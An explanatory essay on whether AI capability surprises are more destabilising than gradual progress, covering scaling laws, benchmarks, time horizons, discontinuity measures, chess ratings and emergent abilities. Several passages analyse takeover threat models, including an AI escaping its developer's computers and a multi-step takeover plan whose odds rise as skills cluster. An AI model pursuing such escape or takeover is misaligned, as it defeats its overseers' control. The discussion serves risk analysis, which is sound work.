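# Capability surprises in AI: whether sudden jumps are more destabilising than gradual progress

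## The claim and the background it needs

A capability surprise is a gain in what an AI system can do that informed people had thought unlikely by that date. "Capability" here means what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, so a model can have a capability for months before anyone notices. People who work on AI safety and AI governance (how companies and states should control the technology) care about these surprises because laws, budgets, staffing plans and security habits depend on guesses about what machines can do.

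A strong claim that builds on that observation is that advanced AI is dangerous chiefly because its abilities arrive unexpectedly, and that institutions fail when this happens even if nobody means harm. For example, a tribunal that hears appeals against refused welfare claims might have enough judges for a thousand cases a month. If a new model unexpectedly turned out to write excellent appeals, and thirty thousand people, most of them with a fair case, filed one that spring, the tribunal would be overwhelmed even though nobody had cheated, the model had done what its users asked, and no engineer had made a mistake.

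The claim has no canonical text or single author, and its parts come from several literatures. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML), has a separate heading for "emergent hazardous capabilities". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on governing the most capable models, distinguishes the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" from two other problems, the difficulty of preventing a released model from causing harm and the speed at which models spread. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists the same problem among the challenges for corporate governance. In security policy, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* calls current AI systems unpredictable and warns that they may have capabilities nobody has thought about yet.

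### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train one in two main stages.

During the first stage, pretraining, developers give the model an enormous body of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and train it to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the right token a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge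 but isn't adapted to a particular use.

Researchers follow the process through the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text. For every token they take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it equals 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

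Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything that happens in the second stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss also depends on how a company cuts its text into tokens, which makes figures from different companies hard to compare.

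The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and each attempt is scored, either from human preferences or by an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Kaplan's examples of what models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Finally, they may connect the model to a web browser, a memory and other tools, which turns it into an agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

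No one writes an AI model's abilities in by hand. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes this point about the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, thinks the intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. His earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". OpenAI makes testable predictions before its large training runs, but the runs are still experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

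### How researchers measure capability

The basic tool for measuring AI capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by a set rule, usually as a percentage. GPQA Diamond, for example, tests scientific reasoning, and SWE-bench Verified tests programming. Benchmarks are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread because each covers a narrow set of tasks and a model may have seen the questions during training, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as data contamination. Benchmarks also saturate. Once the leading models all score close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Two other measures are meant to distinguish between models over a wider range of capability.

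One measure is the time horizon, which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to express difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve to the results, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

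GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so the figure is not how long GPT-5 worked alone. Its success rate also varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people with little background on the task, closer to a new hire than to an employee who knows the project.

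The time-horizon measure also has an upper limit, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Statistical choices affect the results more as models approach that limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

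The other long ruler is a capabilities index, one score that combines many benchmarks. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks in it at 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and relates them as follows:

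expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how fast scores change around 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

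A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they generally do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress.

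Equal steps on the index may not represent equal increases in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from modelling assumptions. Anthropic also has an internal version of the index (AECI). According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores do not match the public ones.

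### The usual sources of risk

Writers on AI risk mostly sort dangers by their cause. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist uses a model to help design a pathogen. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers intended. An accident is unintended harm caused by human error or the failure of a complicated organisation. Structural risk comes from incentives, institutions and interactions rather than a single culprit or faulty machine. The standard example is a race in which each company cuts its safety testing because its rivals have done so.

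*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses nearly the same scheme. Its four headings, with the type of cause in brackets, are malicious use (intentional), rogue AIs (internal), organisational risks (accidental) and the AI race ("environmental/structural"). Unpredictability has no separate heading. The tribunal could perhaps go under structural risk, but that category is wide and also covers harms that everyone saw coming.

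### The argument in four premises

Put together, the pieces from the different literatures make an argument with four premises:

1. Important capabilities arrive unexpectedly.
2. An unexpected gain in capability does more damage than the same gain would if it arrived expectedly or gradually.
3. Malice, misuse and misalignment do not fully explain this damage.
4. Some preparations reduce the damage, and people would neglect them if they did not treat unpredictability as a problem in itself.

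Premise 1 concerns the gap between forecasts and events. The word "important" excludes trivial surprises, such as a model that turns out to be good at limericks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a version of the premise when it says that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a developer has built and released a system. Pachocki gives a forward-looking version in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss falls into a particular range, does not know what they will be, and allows that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about OpenAI's published loss curve, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

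The second premise compares different ways the same capability could arrive. The tribunal might have hired judges or simplified its forms if models had become good at writing appeals over eight years, or if it had known two years ahead. Slow progress gives time to adjust during the change, while advance notice gives time to prepare, even for a change that comes in a day. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how fast AI will change society, frames its question in terms of pace, contrasting progress gradual enough for people and institutions to adapt with jumps that lead to massive disruption.

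In premise 3, the argument goes further than some of the works it borrows from. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) observes that developers could train a model with dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons design, without seeking those skills. The developer therefore need not have bad intentions, but whoever uses the model afterwards still might. Anderljung and colleagues likewise consider harms from "intentional misuse or accident", and worry that an unnoticed capability will reach criminals and hostile governments. The assembled argument also covers damage that would remain if every user were well-meaning and every model obedient. The word "fully" still allows for malice to account for much of the harm in any particular case.

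Premise 4 makes the argument practical. Its first half is that useful preparations exist. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests developing tools to inspect models and foresee jumps, having large research groups scan models for many capabilities that nobody has yet observed, and deliberately planting hidden functions in models to test whether detection methods find them. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. The second half is a guess that these preparations need separate attention. If ordinary work against misuse and misalignment would produce them anyway, a separate field for surprises adds nothing, and the premise fails even if the other three are true.

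If the four premises hold, unpredictability is a hazard that deserves work of its own. To show that it is the chief hazard of advanced AI, a defender must also compare it with the other dangers and answer a rival view that the main danger lies in slow trends everyone can see.

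## What makes a gain in capability a surprise

The flood of appeals to the tribunal in the earlier example could have had several causes. One new model may have written legal prose far better than the trend in earlier models had suggested. Models may instead have kept to the trend, but improved so fast that they went from useless to excellent in eighteen months. They may also have improved slowly for years until their appeals were good enough to file without a lawyer. Or the developer may have known about the capability since the autumn, while the tribunal found out in the spring. People call all of these "sudden", so they often misunderstand each other.

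| Term | Definition | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | One advance lifts a measured trend well above where its past course would have put it | Years of earlier progress that came at once |
| High speed | A measure of capability rises a lot per year, on trend or off it | Units or doublings per year |
| Threshold crossing | Smooth growth in a skill takes success at some goal from rare to routine in a short part of the skill's history | Time from, say, 10% success to 90% |
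| Hidden arrival | The developer knows of a gain before the people it affects | Time between the two discoveries |

Each of these can happen alone. The Swedish Chess Computer Association publishes ratings of chess programs. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds a jump in those ratings in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress. By then the best program had already passed the best human, the ratings were public, and the long-run pace was modest, so the jump was only a discontinuity, and a small one. Chess programs crossed a threshold when they overtook human players, but this happened slowly and in public, and the record from 1984 to 2018 contains no jump worth ten years or more of progress.

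Progress can also be fast without a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) considers a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the trend would never break, although for people living through it the effect might be much the same as a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* likewise separates a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. Even very fast growth in a skill crosses no threshold while the skill is still too weak to be useful.

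A hidden arrival need not be abrupt, because a company can keep quiet about an ordinary gain. For example, its translation model might improve slightly, on schedule, and the company might tell nobody, including translators, for six months.

### Surprise depends on the forecaster

None of the four is a surprise by definition. For that, somebody must have expected something else. Take a dated statement, such as "by next June a model will win 80% of the appeals it drafts", and the probability *p* that a forecaster gave it. If it comes true, the natural measure of that forecaster's surprise is

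surprise = −log₂ *p*

A language model's loss is the average of this quantity over tokens. Here the logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is the bit. An event with a probability of 50% carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1% carries 6.6. If the ministry that funds the tribunal had given the statement a probability of 2% and the laboratory that built the model had given it 60%, the ministry's surprise would be 5.6 bits and the laboratory's 0.7. The laboratory may have had private test results or just thought harder about public ones.

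Whether a gain is a surprise depends on when it happens, because one that would astonish people next year may be what everyone expects for 2030. A single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Someone who gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred possible gains should expect about five of them to happen. It would be more worrying if thirty did. Forecasters who only ever predict that AI will "transform the law soon" are also a concern, because they give no probability to check.

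### Measuring a jump in years

To size a discontinuity, AI Impacts asks how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Five years ago a measure stood at 600, and it had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of earlier progress, and five years really did pass, so this is a 95-year discontinuity:

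size = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which examined 38 technological trends, calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more.

Subtracting the elapsed time gives a discontinuity of zero for a technology that stagnates for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in a day, even though the jump would startle everyone. Conversely, the first item of any kind counts as infinitely many years of progress, as when the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. AI Impacts therefore treats such cases separately.

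Measuring a jump in years of progress takes a good deal of judgement. Researchers must first choose a metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost. Researchers must also choose a curve to extrapolate. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself rising. Estimates differ even for the small chess jump, which the case study puts at four years and dates to 2008. Elsewhere, AI Impacts describes what looks like the same jump as a bit over five years, in 2007.

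The investigation found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but its researchers judged only 20 of them "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. For the others, the earlier data were often too sparse or erratic to support a single trend line. The robust jumps come closest to surprise in the sense of forecast error, because a forecaster who had sensibly allowed for a wide range would not be surprised by a result far from the best guess.

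### The problem of units

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, the essay that likened Epoch AI's index to IQ. To say that one model was a big leap and another a small step, researchers need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale.

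For a score to mean what people want it to mean, it must reflect what the test is meant to measure, and that must track what people care about. Both relationships can be loose if the score is only used to rank models, but they must be almost perfect if it is used to judge the size of the gaps between them. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, which may be useless until it gets the last fraction of a percent right, and a machine that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative at almost any success rate. Equal increases in score would mean quite different things in the two cases.

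The same update can look like a huge leap or ordinary progress, depending on how capability is measured. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, that update was a greater advance than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured by the 80% time horizon, it was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Lewis also finds that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points on METR's tasks. By that rule, the update was worth roughly eight points.

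The years-of-progress measure avoids part of this problem. It depends on when the old curve would have reached the new value, and that date is the same in any units if everyone extends the same curve. But a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another, so people using different scales may extend different curves. Suppose a score doubles every year from 1 to 16, and a year later a new model reaches 64. If the trend was doubling, the model came one year early. If the trend was the average yearly gain of 3.75 points, the 48 new points equal 12.8 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 11.8 years, enough to count as moderate.

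The tests also change. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both appear to speed up around 2024. Lewis suspects that the way the two measures are built produces the speed-up in both, though many people take their agreement as confirmation that it is real. METR's suite joins a set of very short software actions to a set of longer tasks, and the speed-up begins at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. Newer benchmarks in Epoch's index separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

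Even without a good y-axis for capability, rankings mostly hold up, and so do rough comparisons of very unequal gaps. Lewis's example is democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Real-world effects also remain useful. For cybersecurity, Lewis suggests looking at incidents, insurance premiums and recorded software flaws, and for AI in general considers economic indicators the least bad summary, though they lag. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking milestones, usage and economic impact, and comparing old and new outputs side by side. A commenter under *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* writes that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with this view.

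Forecast error can measure surprise without a scale for capability. A forecast such as "A model will find a serious flaw in this browser by March" either comes true or doesn't. The forecaster still has to choose an event that matters.

### How fast did computers overtake chess players?

Chess is the friendliest place to test claims about thresholds, because being good at chess is very nearly the same thing as winning at chess. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap *d* between a player's rating and the opponent's predicts the result:

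expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A draw counts as half a win. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 50%, and a player rated 100 points higher expects to score about 64%, whether the two are beginners or champions.

A chess program that gains a steady 50 Elo points a year needs about 15 years to go from losing 90% of its games against a grandmaster to winning 90%. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points, so the program has to climb from 382 points behind to 382 points ahead, a total of 763 after rounding. A popular account is therefore inconsistent when it combines this rate with an abrupt reversal in which a grandmaster expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

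| Computer's rating minus grandmaster's | Computer's expected score | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| −382 | 10% | 0 |
| −200 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 7.6 |
| +200 | 76% | 11.6 |
| +382 | 90% | 15.3 |

A reversal in ten years would require a gain of about 76 points a year. At 50 points a year, the grandmaster would still score about 34% at the end of the decade. Perhaps programs did improve unusually fast in those years, which include the 2008 jump. AI Impacts attributes that jump partly to faster test computers, which the Swedish association introduced at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. If programs did improve unusually fast then, the story fails as an example of steady progress.

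Over the longer record, progress was slower still. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level, a rating of around 800 in 1957, to above the best human. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, while the highest rating any human had reached was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The average gain was 43 points a year. Kasparov had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but one match doesn't establish who has the higher rating.

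Even the 2006 date is uncertain, because programs earn their ratings largely against other programs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Swedish association cut computer ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top ratings were too high compared with those of humans. If programs gain 50 points a year, a correction of that size moves the crossing by two years.

### From gradual skill to sudden danger

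Critics of stories in which an AI seizes power often point out that AI has improved gradually, so a whole set of dangerous abilities is unlikely to appear at once. A counter-argument from 2026 is that these critics confuse an underlying skill with the outcome people care about. Even if an AI gained only one IQ point a day, it would go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably doing so in a fairly short period. Programming is the main recent example. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers. Nine months later, after gradual improvement, Opus 4.5 could take over much of their work.

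The second half of the argument is that dangerous abilities may arrive close together, because escaping from a developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research all seem to depend on general intelligence. A model that gains the last missing ability could then be dangerous with little warning, even if the model before it was harmless.

The basic point is correct. Smooth growth in a skill can reverse who wins, as it did in chess. The reversal is more sudden when skill grows faster, or when a smaller gain in skill takes success from rare to routine. At the chess programs' pace, going from a 10% success rate to 90% takes 15 years, and if "reliably" means 99%, going from 1% to 99% takes 32. The IQ example feels sudden mainly because a point a day is 365 points a year, which is smooth but fast. Much of the danger in this argument therefore comes from rapid growth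 combined with a threshold.

AI might well improve that fast. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* notes that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles, while a very rough calculation gives human brains about 300 points per doubling in size. On those figures, the full reversal would take about 13 to 25 doublings for a system that scales like a chess program, and two and a half for one that scales like a brain.

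Clustering strengthens the argument only modestly. Suppose a takeover requires four independent steps, each with a success rate that follows the chess curve, and all four skills rise together. The plan's chance of success then goes from 10% to 90% over about 586 points, or 12 years, compared with 763 points, or 15 years, for a single step. If the skills mature at different times, the timing depends on the slowest. For general performance, where no single skill is essential, AI Impacts argues that combining many narrow skills that pass through the human range at different times probably wouldn't make the overall change much faster.

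History is also mild evidence against the idea that adding one last missing piece could cause a sudden jump. A machine that must match people at every part of a job before it can replace them will be far better than people at some parts by the time it does. AI Impacts replies that the same should be true whenever one process replaces another, which is common, while large jumps are rare. People can usually introduce a new technology alongside the old way of working, so the change is gradual. But an AI acting against human wishes wouldn't need anyone to adopt it, so the comparison is weaker for the most dangerous cases.

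The programming example also has a problem. Lewis agrees that AI agents have changed software work, and points out that time horizons stayed on trend throughout, as expected if steady progress crossed a threshold. But Lewis also suggests that earlier models may already have been good enough, and that products and habits took time to catch up. If so, the models crossed the skill threshold some time before late 2025, when programmers abruptly changed how they used them.

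The argument comes with its own caveats. Dangerous abilities might appear separately, which would give researchers time to study each one while the rest were still weak. But nobody may think to test for some of them, and if the ability to do AI research arrives early, it could speed up all the others. A long wait for the last ability isn't obviously reassuring either, because the others keep improving in the meantime. It is also unclear what anyone would do if they learned that a model was becoming superhumanly persuasive.

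The largest difference from chess is that the threshold is unknown. Anyone could have extended the trend in published ratings to make a fair guess, years ahead, at when computers would pass the world champion. There is no rating for the defences that a virus designer or a manipulator has to beat. Even perfectly smooth progress can therefore end in a surprise, because nobody knows what level of capability would beat those defences.

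### Hard cases

In 2009, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai added about 90 years' worth of progress at once to the height of the world's tallest building, by AI Impacts' measure. It surprised hardly anyone, because it had been under construction in full view for years. Similarly, if a developer announced an AI model's test results a year before its release and everyone believed them, the release would be a discontinuity but not a capability surprise. It might still do damage if people used the year badly.

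A smooth trend that nobody watches is harder to classify, because there is no forecast to compare it with. Asking informed people afterwards what they would have predicted is unreliable, since most will remember having seen it coming. Plans are better evidence of what people expected. A tribunal that employs enough judges for a thousand cases a month has in effect forecast its caseload, even if no official wrote down a probability. The flood of appeals was a surprise by that standard, even if the trend behind it was smooth.

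A surprise can also come from discovering that an old model has had an ability all along. This differs from a hidden arrival because the developer didn't know about the ability either. People had wrongly believed that no existing model could do this. Record-keeping can then make the discovery look like a sudden advance. When AI Impacts knows only that some progress occurred between 2010 and 2015, for example, it records the gain under 2015. Researchers can correct the date by testing older models again, but that doesn't help the people who have to defend against the ability, since by then anyone with access to the model may have been able to use it for a year.

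## Why abilities can surprise when training is predictable

Developers can usually predict a large model's loss before they train it, but not which tasks the finished model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this puts companies in an awkward position, because predictable loss lets them spend heavily on a training run with little fear that it will fail, even though nobody knows exactly which abilities they will get for the money.

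OpenAI's recent models show the same contrast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a digest of Pachocki's essay, puts the loss of GPT-4 at about 0.91 and that of the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.5 and 2.1, so the newer model chose on average among slightly fewer plausible next tokens. Nobody could have predicted new theorems from that difference, even allowing for the later training that presumably helped produce them.

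### Scaling laws for loss

Researchers call the regular fall in loss a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of the computation used:

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and *a* and *b* are constants. Taking logarithms gives log *L* = log *a* − *b* log *C*, so plotting log *L* against log *C* produces a straight line. A developer can therefore train some small, cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of the expensive model it plans to build. The exponent *b* was only about 0.05, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

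Loss follows similar curves as model size and the amount of data increase. Ganguli and colleagues compare these inputs to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits what the others can do. The curves must eventually flatten because some of what people write is impossible to predict, so researchers often add a constant for the loss that no model can remove.

A scaling law also describes only one way of training. If engineers find a better algorithm or better data, the whole curve shifts, and OpenAI's published losses for 13 models may show such a shift. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An outsider who extended the old line would have predicted far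 too high a loss by the autumn, even if every training run inside OpenAI had gone to plan. OpenAI measured these losses on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one skill affects very little of that text, so a skill can improve sharply while loss stays on its predicted curve. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer to an addition problem. If the model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its overall loss would fall by 0.000005, too little to notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

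Some abilities improve sharply from one model size to the next. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) got less than 1% of three-digit sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Google's program-writing models solved 6% of a set of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after barely improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size. But only a few sizes were tested. The full GPT-3 was 13 times as large as the next version down, and its skill at addition might have grown quite gradually at the sizes in between.

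### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues plotted scores on many tasks against training computation for several families of models, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On tasks such as unscrambling words, modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

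A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models were sometimes right, but too rarely for a short test to show it.

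Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

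The limits of a test add to the effect. Guessing gives a score of 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Later models had little room to raise their scores, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Scores on a fixed test like this can rise rapidly in the middle of the range and barely change at either end, even if the models improve at a steady rate.

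Later work suggests that some jumps are real. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes studies in which sharp jumps remained under scores that give partial credit. The review also reports that pretraining loss predicts abilities better than model size does, and that models may do no better than chance on a hard task until their loss falls below a critical value. Researchers can monitor loss, but they cannot know the critical value until a model has reached it. Even then, two models with nearly identical loss may perform very differently on the same task (Patel, 2026).

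Luck in training also matters. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting weights and the random order of its data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained models repeatedly with different seeds. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that mastered the task and one that didn't. The chance of success changed gradually with model size, but anyone who trained a single model of each size might see either a sudden breakthrough or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds. Much of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, so it's unclear how large the effect is in leading models. Developers can hardly find out by repeating full-size training runs many times, because that would cost too much.

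### A task of 500 steps

All-or-nothing scoring has its most dramatic effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent:

probability of success = *p*^*n*

On a 500-step task, an agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds 0.7% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 61% of the time. A tester who looked at single steps would find the two agents nearly indistinguishable, but a customer would find only the second useful enough to pay for.

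The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Average errors in 500 steps | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1.3 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.125% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.3 | 73% |

The jump between years 2 and 5 is an effect of the measure, in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense. The agent improves at the same rate throughout, and a count of its errors would fall steadily. But for most people, the last column matters more. A hospital can't use a drug order that is correct except for the dose, and a thief who breaks through every layer of a company's network except the one around the customer database doesn't get the data. For them, the agent really does go from useless to useful in about three years.

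Attackers may reach that point sooner, because they can try again. At 0.7% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 48% chance of at least one success, provided that the attacker loses little by failing and failures don't alert the defenders. An agent too unreliable for any employer could therefore already be useful to a criminal.

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. They can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies. Their failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 failed consistently on some of METR's tasks, which suggests that those tasks required something it couldn't do. When a new model gains a missing ability like that, success can rise abruptly even if the model is no more reliable at anything else.

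### Reinforcement learning

In December 2026, during a debate about using loss to set limits on training, Kaplan published figures showing how much this measure can miss because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The scores below are on AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index, and come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
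|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company. The three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet the last scored more than ten points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 as "reasoning models", which work through a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

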